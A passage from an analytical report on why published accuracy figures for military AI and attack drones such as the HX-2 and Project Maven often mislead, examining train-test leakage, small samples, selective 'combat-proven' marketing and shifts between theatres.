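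Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, also depends on how many of the cases in a test are damaged. Dietrich and colleagues raised their threshold until precision reached 90 per cent, which reduced recall from 85 to 47 per cent. The model then raised false alarms in 2.7 per cent of intact cases. Judging from these rates, about a third of the test cases were damaged. In a city where the fighting had damaged 3 per cent of buildings, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 35 per cent.

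The AUCs of 0.88 and 0.76 describe the same method, so a defence ministry could be misled if it chose between two companies' products by the AUCs they quoted. It would need to run both products on the same images, with the same labels and the same definition of an intact building.

### Leaving out a whole war

A developer can estimate more directly how a model will do in a new war by testing it on footage from a war left out of its training data. With labelled footage from four theatres, the developer can train on three and test on the fourth, then repeat this until each theatre has been left out once.

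Researchers have to keep data from the left-out theatre out of every decision, including which alarm threshold and which version of the model to use. Otherwise the result will overstate the model's accuracy, as it does when the threshold for Mariupol is chosen using data from Mariupol.

The developer also needs a score from a model trained on part of the data from the left-out theatre. Without it, a poor result in Aleppo could mean that the model transfers badly or that Aleppo is difficult for any model. Ślesiński and colleagues reported both scores, which makes their small study useful.

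Four theatres give only four results, however many million frames they contain. If the next war differed from these four only as much as they differ from one another, each of the five would be equally likely to give the worst score, so the chance of the new war scoring below all the others would be one in five. The risk would be higher with a new enemy or an unfamiliar climate.

None of the trained models described above has been tested this way across wars. The experiments tested models on cities left out of the training data within Syria or Ukraine, or applied a model trained on natural disasters to a war. Dietrich and colleagues had tested their tool only in Ukraine, though they expected it to adapt well elsewhere with enough local data for further training. The test would be fairly cheap to run for building damage, because Ballinger has released his labelled buildings and the radar images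 are free. A research group could train a model on Ukraine, Syria and Iraq and test it on Gaza.

Large general-purpose models trained on many kinds of satellite data may transfer better than the older networks, but *A Comparative Deep Learning Approach to Battle Damage Detection* (2026) describes them as still poorly validated for this task.

### Frames from the same flight

Near-identical frames can badly inflate a test score even when an archive covers many flights. Suppose an archive has 50 flights of 200 frames each, and a developer randomly picks 20 per cent of the frames for testing. The chance that both neighbours of a typical test frame are in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, so about 96 per cent of test frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set.

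The table uses invented accuracies to show how the train-test split alone changes the score. In this example, the model is right on 95 per cent of frames when it has trained on a neighbouring frame, on 65 per cent of other frames from the same war and on 45 per cent of frames from a different war.

| What the developer holds out | Test frames with a neighbour in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames | 96% | 94% |
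| Whole flights | 0% | 65% |
| A whole theatre | 0% | 45% |

The random split also makes the score look more certain than it is. With 2,000 independent test frames, the margin of error on 94 per cent would be about one point. But the frames come from only 50 flights, and a model tends to get frames from the same flight right or wrong together. If a developer holds out ten whole flights for testing and accuracy typically varies by 15 points from one flight to another, the margin is about 10 points.

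Holding out whole flights is not always enough, because two crews may film the same tree line on the same afternoon. A careful developer therefore also groups footage by place and date. Mueller and colleagues dealt with the same problem by keeping all images of a square together, although neighbouring squares could still end up on opposite sides of their split.

The radio study described earlier shows that the problem also occurs with data other than images. Developers can also test across seasons, without waiting for a second war, by leaving one season's data out of training. Kostiv and colleagues, for example, could train their vehicle tracker on summer videos and test it on the rest, though that would leave only about 17 videos for testing.

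### The Air Force model that was confidently wrong

The best-known military example is much less well documented than the satellite studies. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021). The program first received data from a sensor aimed at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then from another sensor used to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, but its confidence in those answers was 90 per cent.

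A well-calibrated model with that confidence would have been wrong about 10 per cent of the time, not 75. The gap of 65 percentage points is far larger than the average of about 12 in Rosenfeld and Garg's civilian tests.

The sensor and the number of missiles changed in this test along with the viewing angle. People often cite it as evidence that a change of angle can ruin a model, and the angle may well have been the main cause, but the test does not isolate its effect. Simpson blamed the training data. He did not say how many images the test used or whether the 25 per cent was precision, recall or something else. He was also warning about fragile AI, so he had a reason to choose a dramatic case.

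The test still shows that a military model can fail badly without any sign of it. The Air Force discovered this experimental model's failure by trying a second sensor. Collecting enough varied data to prevent such failures is harder, because Chinese and Russian missile launchers are much less accessible than the pedestrians a self-driving car company can photograph from every angle.

### Applying these results to classified systems

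The arithmetic of false alarms and the problem of near-identical frames affect classified systems as much as open ones. The satellite studies also give good reason to expect classified systems to lose some accuracy in a new place, since the loss appeared with different models and with both optical and radar images. A ministry that claims its detector is an exception should be able to show results from a region it left out of training.

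The accuracy losses in these experiments are not a reliable estimate of what military models would lose. Gapp and colleagues had about 4,000 Ukrainian buildings for further training, while Avengers Labs has 5 million frames from tens of thousands of flights. A model trained on such varied footage may lose much less accuracy in a new place or conflict. The network that Mueller and colleagues trained on Aleppo is also old by 2026 standards.

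Damaged buildings are unusually easy for software to identify. They don't move, maps often show their outlines, and nobody disguises them to fool the software. By contrast, a drone may see a tank for only a few seconds, and the crew may have hidden it under a camouflage net.

Ballinger's results are the most encouraging but may be the least relevant to weapons. His method works in several wars partly because it compares each pixel with its own earlier values. A drone detector usually has no earlier picture of the same vehicle, so it must rely on training data from other vehicles, often in other places.

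Armed forces could settle much of this with data they already have. Ukraine's ministry could train a model on all but one region or one winter at a time, then test it on the part left out. The Pentagon could do the same with its drone video from different theatres. Both could publish the scores without releasing any footage.

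## Trials on proving grounds and at the front

In the satellite experiments, nobody was trying to defeat the software. A drone maker can test its product on a proving ground or against a real enemy at the front. Testers on a proving ground choose the target, the weather and the jamming, and can count every miss, whereas at the front the enemy chooses much of this and the crew has to put fighting ahead of keeping records.

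The HX-2, an attack drone from the Munich company Helsing, is the best public case for comparing results from proving grounds with results from the front. Helsing claims hit rates close to 100 per cent in military tests. According to a Ukrainian document, the drone scored five hits in 14 missions at the front.

### The HX-2 on proving grounds

The HX-2 drone weighs 12 kilograms, flies up to 100 kilometres and carries its warhead into the target. The crew launches it from a catapult and usually flies it towards something a reconnaissance drone has found. Its software can then pick out a target in the camera picture. A Ukrainian commander says in Deutsche Welle's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) that once the pilot confirms the choice, the drone flies the rest of the way by itself.

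Helsing (2026) said in a January statement that the HX-2 had consistently hit its targets on all or nearly all flights in military tests in Germany, the UK and Kenya. Public accounts of these tests contain few numbers.

The clearest result comes from a secret comparison at the Munster training area in Germany in October 2025. The HX-2 reportedly hit its target in all 17 launches, while a rival drone, Stark's Virtus, missed twice, according to Kohanets and Frolova in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025) relays Financial Times reporting and describes the 17 launches as successful test flights, which may not mean they all hit. The drones carried no live warheads. According to a newspaper report quoted by the German campaign group IMI, the testers wanted to check accuracy,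 assess the software and train future operators.

In Kenya the same month, British soldiers flew all but the first of 15 HX-2 launches (Molinelli, 2025, *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya*), which made the test more realistic than a demonstration by company staff. The heat reached 35 degrees and torrential rain turned roads into rivers, according to Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*. Molinelli doesn't say how many of the 15 launches ended in a hit, but Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)* reports five HX-2 hits at the British event. Five hits in 15 attacks would be a rate of one third, but the five may cover only part of the exercise, and neither article clarifies this.

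In December 2025 Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior soldier, said both drones had a hit probability above 90 per cent in recent tests. Stark's Virtus had missed in all four attempts in Germany and Kenya only weeks before. Stark may have fixed the faults quickly, or the later tests may have been easier. It is impossible to tell which from Breuer's figure without a description of the tests.

The HX-2 has since hit 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. Helsing told Rozouvan (2026, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*) that the drone had a "100% strike rate" during three weeks of flights in Portugal in autumn 2026. Some targets were moving, and jamming blocked satellite navigation all the way to the target. That is a harder test than most, though Helsing didn't say how many flights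 there were. Jamming of the radio link between drone and pilot, which had caused trouble in Ukraine, is a different problem.

The German armed forces then tested the HX-2 with live warheads in November 2026. Their procurement office announced that the HX-2 and Virtus had both passed, but did not disclose the number of shots or hits (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). These trials covered only the approach to the target and the effect of the warhead.

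### Five hits in 14 missions

The front-line figures became public in January 2026. Militarnyi's *WELT*, a summary of an investigation by the newspaper Die Welt, describes a Ukrainian document that reached Germany's defence ministry. According to the document, the HX-2 hit its target in five of 14 cases. *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), a POLITICO article republished by ECCI, gives the same numbers from internal ministry information. The two newsrooms almost certainly saw figures for the same 14 missions, so the POLITICO article confirms that the figures exist but adds no further missions.

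Both articles attribute most of the failures to technical problems rather than Russian countermeasures. The video link was unstable and the drone had trouble acquiring targets. POLITICO describes a third problem as "rigid sensor systems", and Militarnyi calls it "rigid touch control technology", which looks like a translation error. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* describes a fixed camera without zoom, which makes more sense. Operators had to fly dangerously close to identify a target, and lost drones doing so. Defence24 also blames Russian jamming for the low hit rate. This contradicts POLITICO, but when the picture breaks up, a pilot cannot easily tell whether the transmitter is weak or being jammed.

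Bloomberg had reported other problems shortly before, based mainly on a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025. According to Kyiv Post, the presentation put the share of HX-2s that launched in front-line tests by a Ukrainian regiment at only 25 per cent. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed the catapult. Helsing's drones also lacked the components for three promised AI functions, according to the presentation: guidance to the target area, visual target acquisition and guidance on the final approach. A ministry spokeswoman said that the ministry's management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation.

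Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and denied that the HX-2 often failed at launch. In its January statement, it said that Ukraine had approved the drone for front-line use and listed it in a central ordering system. It also said that it was delivering several hundred a month, that more than six units wanted to order the drone, and that the unit that had tested it had asked for over 1,000 more. Kutielieva and Balachuk report in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* that the company called the hit rate of the first flights "encouraging". The units' requests suggest that some soldiers found the drone useful, but they are weaker evidence than a purchase would be, because Germany pays for the drones.

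Helsing also told POLITICO that Ukrainian forces had flown only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s at the front, too few for reliable conclusions. This is a fair objection to quoting 36 per cent as the drone's hit rate, but it applies equally to the company's claim that the front-line tests were a success and to the 17 flights at Munster.

Deutsche Welle's reporter watched a crew prepare an HX-2 drone near Pokrovsk in the spring of 2026, on a day the soldiers had chosen for its good weather. The motor failed to start on the first attempt. The crew also had trouble connecting the drone to the ground station, which a sergeant said happens occasionally. The drone took off on the next attempt, but clouds had moved in, and the crew aborted the flight after the pilot had difficulty navigating. On its next mission, without the reporter present, the crew hit a truck and recorded the strike from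 a reconnaissance drone. Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had still not flown often enough at the front for a fundamental assessment. When asked in April about the drone's current hit rate, the company did not answer.

Soldiers have given other figures, measured in different ways. Die Welt, as quoted by IMI, reported hits or near hits in about 40 per cent of missions by the unit of a soldier named Jura. Including near hits makes this figure generous. Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade put the hit rate at about 80 per cent in a UNITED24 Media video, according to DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, but this is a share of launched drones and excludes any that failed to leave the catapult.

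An industry source told Rozouvan in October 2026 that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in a year, and that users liked the HX-2's ability to reach targets near Donetsk, where jamming stops drones that rely on Starlink satellites. 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (2026) cites a warning from the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express that independent sources can hardly check these claims yet. If the industry source is right, there should now be enough flights to measure the hit rate. A count of hits in 2,000 missions would give it to within about two percentage points, but Rozouvan's article doesn't include one.

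### Which failures involved AI?

An attack drone has to get through several stages, and AI matters mainly in the later ones.

| Stage | Faults reported for the HX-2 | Likely type |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Catapult failures; motor did not start | Mechanical |
| Flight under the pilot's control | Unstable video; lost connection to the ground station | Radio |
| Navigation | Difficulty under an overcast sky | Unclear |
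| Finding the target | Fixed camera without zoom; limited target acquisition | Camera, possibly AI |
| Final approach | Malfunctions in target tracking | AI |

The last row comes from Jura's unit. It lost about 15 per cent of its drones to gunfire and tracking malfunctions combined, so tracking malfunctions alone must have caused fewer losses. Nearly one in five drones crashed at launch or disappeared in flight because of jamming or technical defects.

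The overall success rate is the product of the rates at each stage, where each rate counts only the drones that got that far. Suppose 90 per cent of drones launch, 80 per cent of those keep their link, 85 per cent of those find their way, 80 per cent of those find the target, and the guidance software steers 95 per cent of those into it. The overall rate is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 47 per cent. Perfect guidance software would raise it only to 49 per cent. A better radio that kept the link 95 per cent of the time would raise it to 55 per cent.

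These rates are invented, but they show how a drone with the same guidance software could score close to 100 per cent at Munster and 36 per cent in Ukraine. On a proving ground, the catapult stands on firm soil, the target is easy to find and engineers are nearby, so the test mostly measures the final approach.

The 14 missions may not have tested the AI at all. The presentation stated that the drones lacked the AI components. If the 14 came from the same batch, which is unclear, the pilots must have flown them to the target by hand. The drones near Pokrovsk in 2026 did have target selection. Their commander said the software could not tell whether a target had already been destroyed, which is a limitation of the AI itself. A burnt-out tank still looks much like an intact one, and Ukraine's strike records would be good training data for telling them apart.

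The enemy can also shoot the drone down. Ukraine's General Staff reported that in one week its forces stopped 7,225 of 7,947 Russian Lancet and Molniya attack drones, almost 91 per cent, according to hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026). The General Staff has a motive to report a high figure, but if the figure is right, even a drone with perfect software would have reached its target only about 9 per cent of the time that week. A hit rate measured at the front therefore depends on the defence as well as the drone.

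### What 14 missions can show

Five hits in 14 is 36 per cent, but a drone with a true hit rate of 25 or 50 per cent could easily produce the same result. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. One common version, Wilson's, uses the observed rate p, the number of missions n and a constant z, which is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

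For five hits in 14, the interval runs from about 16 to 61 per cent, so the document's figures are consistent with a drone that hits on anywhere from one mission in six to three in five.

Even 14 hits in 14 attempts would not rule out a failure rate near 19 per cent. A drone that fails that often has about a 5 per cent chance of hitting 14 times in a row (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05).

| Result | Observed hit rate | True rates it is compatible with |
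|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian front, 5 of 14 | 36% | 16–61% |
| Lithuania, 15 of 17 | 88% | 66–97% |
| Munster, 17 of 17 | 100% | 84–100% |
| Hypothetical, 14 of 14 | 100% | 81–100% |

The HX-2 missed on none of its 17 flights at Munster and on nine of its 14 missions at the front. If the place had made no difference, the chance that all nine misses would occur at the front is about 1 in 10,000. Helsing is right that 14 missions cannot establish the drone's hit rate, but they are enough to show that it did worse at the front than at Munster.

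The test results do not show why they differ. Officials and company representatives told Defence24 that the data came from an earlier configuration of the drone. The two sets of testers may also have counted differently, for example by including or excluding failed launches.

Mission outcomes, like frames from one flight, may also be correlated. If one badly adjusted catapult or one jammer spoiled five missions on the same afternoon, the interval around 36 per cent should be wider. A useful record would therefore list the date, crew, software version and weather for every launch, and the stage at which each failed mission went wrong.

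### Early American drones in Ukraine

American companies had similar trouble in the war's first years, mostly with radio and satellite navigation.

Russian jammers in Ukraine cut the link and reduced the range of Skydio's X2 reconnaissance drone, which transmitted on fixed frequencies. Skydio had built it to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when the military expected to operate in places like Iraq and Afghanistan, with little or no jamming. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, admitted that the X2 was "not a very successful platform on the front lines", according to the Kyiv Independent's *‘Battle-tested in Ukraine’*.

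Skydio told CSIS that it had warned of this weakness beforehand. Its staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned in a new model, the X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate without satellites. One of its navigation methods tracks features on the ground through the drone's cameras. This used to work only below 30 metres, because too few features were visible from higher up, but Skydio extended it to 300 metres. The company has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine. Skydio's account is good evidence that experience at the front helped to improve the product, though it comes from the company itself and includes no success rate.

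Anduril, a large California start-up, sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in 2022. According to DroneXL, four sources told Reuters that the company had misjudged how terrain and Russian jamming would affect the drones. A company spokesperson, Shannon Prior, replied that "everyone was having problems" with the jamming. The improved Ghost X arrived in December 2023, but problems persisted. When a Ghost spun out of control during a US Army exercise in Germany in January 2025, Anduril blamed a rotor malfunction and said it had fixed the fault.

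Two of Anduril's Altius attack drones crashed in US Air Force tests at a Florida proving ground in late 2025, one from about 2,400 metres. Prior called such incidents isolated examples among hundreds of tests, and said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests and deployments. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, has claimed that it destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Neither figure can be used to work out how often the drone hit its target. Britain's defence ministry says the Ukrainian navy is satisfied with the Altius.

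Early in the war, the United States sent Ukraine 700 Switchblade 300s, small attack drones made by AeroVironment that a soldier can carry. About a year later, the US Army said it would stop buying that version. The Kyiv Independent suggests that its high cost and limited success against vehicles may be why. The larger Switchblade 600 is better at destroying armour. AeroVironment did not answer the newspaper's questions.

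There is no good evidence that AI was the main fault in any of these cases. A drone whose link fails may never get close enough to use its target recognition.

The proving-ground failures of Altius and Virtus are more informative than the successes of other drones at similar sites, because a drone that crashes in easy conditions will probably do no better under fire until someone fixes it, while one that succeeds may still fail at the front. Stark said in its defence that it had crashed "hundreds of times" and that this was how it developed its drones. This is a reasonable way to develop a prototype, provided buyers do not mistake the prototype for a finished product. A British defence ministry source told Resilience Media that it was refreshing to see real range tests, compared with "claims of success that are not always easily verified".

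### Evidence that autonomy helps

The most favourable public figure comes from CSIS, which found that autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. It also reports that crews can often achieve an objective with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the success rates, since one success in eight or nine drones is about 12 per cent, and at 75 per cent a crew needs an average of 1.3 drones per target.

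A plausible reason for such a large effect is that a pilot who steers a small drone by video needs a working link until the last second, and jamming is often strongest near the target. If the software takes over before the link fails, the pilot no longer needs the link. The software also helps less experienced pilots, since the final approach is the hardest part to fly. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use such systems in half an hour to a day.

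But the figure comes from a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and some of the interviewees sell the technology. The summary that contains the figure omits the number of flights it covers. According to the summary, the forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", not at a specific point. A drone that lands three metres from a truck might count as a success under that standard but not under a stricter one.

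The comparison may also be unfair to the manually flown drones. Crews probably save the expensive autonomous drones for clear days and visible targets, which would raise their success rate even if the software made no difference. But if crews use them mainly where jamming is worst, the comparison may be unfair to the autonomous drones instead.

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said it worked poorly on tactical drones near the front. It normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters using it struggled to get within range of a target and to follow a moving one.

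The two think tanks also report different ranges. CSIS reports that software can lock onto a target about one kilometre away in combat and up to two kilometres in good conditions. A manufacturer cited by the Institute said that the cameras on small attack drones cannot recognise targets even at 500 metres. Different cameras may explain much of this gap, since a company can sell a module with a good camera that locks on at one kilometre while most drones at the front carry a cheaper one.

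Both armies' choice of drones supports the more cautious view for that period. They turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. These drones are immune to jamming and need no AI, but the armies would have had less reason to adopt them if software had already given them success rates of 70 to 80 per cent at scale. The HX-2 and other new drones have since appeared at the front in larger numbers, so neither study is a good guide to late 2026.

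A fairly small trial could settle whether autonomous guidance helps. A unit could fly identical drones and decide at random, just before each launch, whether the crew may use it. If the true hit rate were 15 per cent without guidance and 75 per cent with it, 20 flights of each kind would produce about three hits without it and 15 with it, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. The unit would also need to include every attempted launch in the results and define a hit beforehand.

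### Test in Ukraine

In 2025 Brave1, the cluster behind the Dataroom, opened an official programme called "Test in Ukraine" to foreign developers of drones, robots, AI and electronic warfare systems. According to CEPA, they can try their products in conditions close to real combat and get direct feedback from front-line users.

A site with Ukrainian jammers and experienced crews may be called "close to real combat," and it does reproduce some of what defeated the Ghost and the X2. But it has no Russian soldiers trying to shoot the drone down, and no enemy who changes frequencies after the first week. It is still probably the best place for a newcomer to start, because testers there can repeat a failed flight and look for the cause.

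CEPA's account includes no hit rates, failure rates or numbers of tests. Soldiers' feedback is very useful to a developer even when it is unpublished, but a foreign buyer needs to know the number of attempts, the conditions and the failures. Without this information, the buyer can't distinguish a company that did badly from one that did well, because both can truthfully advertise that they took part.

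### What "combat-proven" proves

The phrase "combat-proven" has no agreed definition. In late 2024 James Acuna, a former CIA officer who advises on drones, told the Kyiv Independent that no American drone could reach the market without the label "battle-tested in Ukraine". He described a small industry that sells test visits to Western companies. A three-day package cost 3,800 euros and included customs help, a driver, a hotel and a military unit to evaluate the product. Most of these visits took place in the Zhytomyr region, west of Kyiv and hundreds of kilometres from the front.

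A visit like this can show a company whether its drone flies in a Ukrainian winter and what soldiers think of the controls. But it takes place on a proving ground, so it doesn't show how the drone performs against an enemy.

Acuna also said that Ukraine had no comprehensive certificate for drones, and that companies instead collected letters of recommendation from individual units, with results that depended on which unit they asked. As a consultant, he has an interest in casting doubt on other people's tests, but the newspaper found some support for his view. None of the five Ukrainian drone pilots and builders it asked had seen an Anduril product at the front, although Luckey had said that the company had hardware in Ukraine from the second week of the war. These accounts can both be true, because five people see only a small part of a long front and a few dozen drones would be enough to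 make Luckey's claim correct.

Ukraine's formal approvals are better evidence than a letter. Helsing says the HX-2 has been approved. Approval allows units to use the drone, but a buyer can't learn from it how often the drone hits its target.

Selective reporting makes the label even less informative. Suppose a drone has a true hit rate of 35 per cent and 20 units each fly it five times. The chance that at least one unit hits four or five times is about 67 per cent. The company can then quote that unit's rate of 80 per cent or more, supported by a genuine letter and video, and leave out the other 19. This can happen without anyone lying, because satisfied units are more willing to write letters and a hit makes a better film than a motor that won't start. The crew that Deutsche Welle visited had video of the truck it hit, but the aborted flight became public only because a journalist was there.

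Products go through a similar selection, because soldiers stop using drones that fail. A drone still in use at the front after a year is therefore probably better than average. The evidence is stronger when units spend their own money or points and could have bought something else, and weaker when the drones are donated. The Kyiv Independent reported that Ukraine would take American drones for free but showed little interest in buying them, since Ukrainian ones cost far less.

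The label is also attached to a product's name, while the product itself changes. POLITICO could not establish whether the HX-2s that Germany plans to buy are identical to those in Ukraine, and Helsing declined to comment, citing confidentiality.

Israeli companies used this kind of marketing long before the war in Ukraine. Germany leases the Heron TP, a large Israeli drone that IMI describes as combat-proven through Israel's operations in Gaza and the West Bank. IMI opposes both purchases and puts the HX-2 and Virtus, with their record in Ukraine, in the same category. The two records have little in common militarily. Palestinian armed groups cannot jam and shoot down drones on nearly the same scale as Russia, so years of flights over Gaza test a drone's engines and cameras but hardly test its ability to survive against a modern army. Surviving Russian jamming does not show whether a drone's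 software can distinguish a fighter from a civilian in a crowded city.

Ukraine also benefits from the label because it attracts foreign developers and their money. In June 2026, the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media published Litnarovych's *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania*. At about the same time, Helsing told DW that the drone had not flown often enough at the front for a fundamental assessment.

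Germany has not relied on the label alone. In February 2026 it awarded Helsing and Stark initial contracts worth 269 million euros each, despite reported failures of both companies' drones, according to The Jerusalem Post. But Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that in November Germany's firm orders still covered only qualification, the formal testing a weapon must pass before the armed forces use it.

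## Systems moved from one theatre to another

When an armed force moves a system from one war to another, the targets, weather, enemy and crews usually change together, and sometimes the sensors do too. A good or bad result therefore has several possible explanations, unlike in a controlled trial, where only one thing changes. Few such moves have produced public figures, and most of those figures are second-hand. The moves are still worth examining because a proving ground cannot reproduce the conditions of another war.

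### Maven in the jungle and the snow

*Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Katrina Manson's book, reports that Maven models had a success rate of 70 per cent in Afghanistan but only 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy in the Philippines fell to 30 per cent or lower, and that the objects differed as well as the background. Neither account defines accuracy. If it means recall, the models missed 30 of every 100 objects in Afghanistan and 70 in the Philippines.

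The move to Ukraine in February 2022 was a bigger change, because American analysts were now looking for tanks in the snow, often in satellite images instead of drone video. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The models also couldn't distinguish a working tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing strike damage.

Manson recounts in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the Americans obtained more satellite images, including some of the long Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had companies such as Microsoft and Amazon retrain the models overnight. The models' scores then began to recover.

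Retraining probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the snow also melted that spring, which would have raised the old models' scores too. Tanks standing nose to tail on a road are also unusually easy to find, and if the team tested its new models on more pictures of the same column, the scores would have been inflated in the same way as with frames from a single flight. Running the old and new models on the same snowy pictures of a different place would have shown how much the retraining achieved, but Manson doesn't mention such a test.

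The best-known figures for Maven in Ukraine come from Bloomberg's reporting, summarised in York's (2024) Kyiv Independent article *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, dropping to 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of the same reporting, gives the 60 and 84 per cent figures for "objects", so the test may not have covered only tanks.

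York gives no figure for soldiers in snow, where half-buried vehicles are hard for anyone to spot. If the soldiers' score also fell by half, the problem was mostly the pictures, but if they still found 80 per cent, it was mostly the model. The recovery after retraining suggests it was the model, since retraining can't help a model find a tank that the image doesn't show, but the melting snow weakens that argument.

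Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team struggled to measure accuracy partly because it had no human baseline. The 84 per cent is such a baseline, at least for analysts working with one army corps. But neither summary makes clear whether the soldiers and the software saw the same images, or how long the soldiers had. Time matters because an analyst can be much slower than the software. *Point, click, destroy* describes how an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the Americans later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. People probably remember this one incident because the analyst was slow, but a less accurate model could still be useful if it looks at places that no human has time to check.

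False alarms limit that advantage. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Suppose, for illustration, that the models had searched 1,000 square kilometres to find the 267 possible targets that the Americans passed to Ukraine on their busiest day. Analysts would have had to reject 10,000 false detections, and fewer than 3 per cent of all detections would have been correct. At three seconds each, the rejections alone would have taken more than eight hours. The Americans may have deliberately accepted many false alarms to avoid missing tanks. A system with this error rate could still be valuable in Ukraine, but it would need many people to check its detections.

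More recent official figures measure speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency produced Maven's image-recognition models, said in May 2025 that Maven had 20,000 active users and that the delay before its models return a result had improved by 80 per cent in about a year (Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). He said the best way to judge the year was to measure "how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the models process new data. Speed is a poor measure of how well a model transfers between theatres, because a model can process images of snow as fast as images of desert and still miss the tanks in the snow.

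To prepare for a possible war over Taiwan, the Pentagon began a large effort in 2023 to gather pictures of Chinese ships. It later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be". Part of the trouble is that some drone boats have only one camera, and ocean spray on the lens can make the software lose track of a ship. A second camera might fix this, but a larger archive of clean pictures will not.

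### Ukrainian air defence in the Gulf

In March 2026 Ukraine sent more than 200 specialists to Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Jordan to help them stop Iranian drones with cheap interceptor drones. Major Timur Khromaev, who worked with the Emirati forces, described the mission to the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne after his return in May, and Militarnyi's *Ukrainians in the Persian Gulf* reports the interview in some detail. Khomenko's *How Ukraine Became the Gulf’s Unexpected Teacher in Drone Warfare* summarises the same interview, so the two articles give only one witness's account.

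Khromaev's hosts had high expectations, joking that all the Shaheds would fall into the bay once the Ukrainians showed what they could do. He told them it didn't work like that, and his team spent much of its time explaining how Ukraine organises command and shares data between units.

Some of the differences he described should have made the job easier. Iranian drones in the Gulf were simpler than the Russian versions, which use several kinds of navigation and control. There were also far fewer of them. Iran launched 2,000 in the first four weeks, or about 71 a day, while Russia had launched more than 1,300 in a single day. That day was presumably a heavy one, so comparing it with an Iranian average exaggerates the gap. The Gulf states also had fighter jets, helicopters and layers of expensive missiles.

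Other differences made it harder. It rained constantly and heavily while Khromaev was there. Humidity and changing temperatures affected radar, electronic warfare and the drones themselves, and the sea was full of boats.

Boats matter partly because a detection network can mistake them for drones. Suppose, using invented rates, that a network recognises 95 per cent of attack drones and mistakes 0.5 per cent of 20,000 other objects a day, such as boats, birds and friendly aircraft, for drones. On a day with 1,300 attack drones, 93 per cent of its alarms would be correct, but on a day with 71, only 40 per cent would be. In the Gulf's busy skies, a false alarm could send an interceptor towards a friendly helicopter.

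Khromaev also said that the coast lacked depth. In much of Ukraine, a drone crosses a long stretch of defended land before it reaches a city, while a drone from Iran can arrive over water at a target just behind the beach. At 180 kilometres an hour, a drone first detected 30 kilometres out arrives in ten minutes, and one detected 300 kilometres out arrives in 100 minutes. If each interception attempt succeeds half the time, coastal defenders with time for one attempt stop 50 per cent of drones, while crews along the inland route who get four independent attempts stop 94 per cent. This difference would arise even if both places used the same interceptor and guidance software.

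A buyer who saw only the 94 per cent figure would expect too much of the interceptor, and one who saw only the 50 per cent figure might blame the software for a problem caused by geography. A fair comparison of the theatres would require both sides to report the result of each attempt as well as the share of drones stopped.

### Sky Map and Merops at Prince Sultan Air Base

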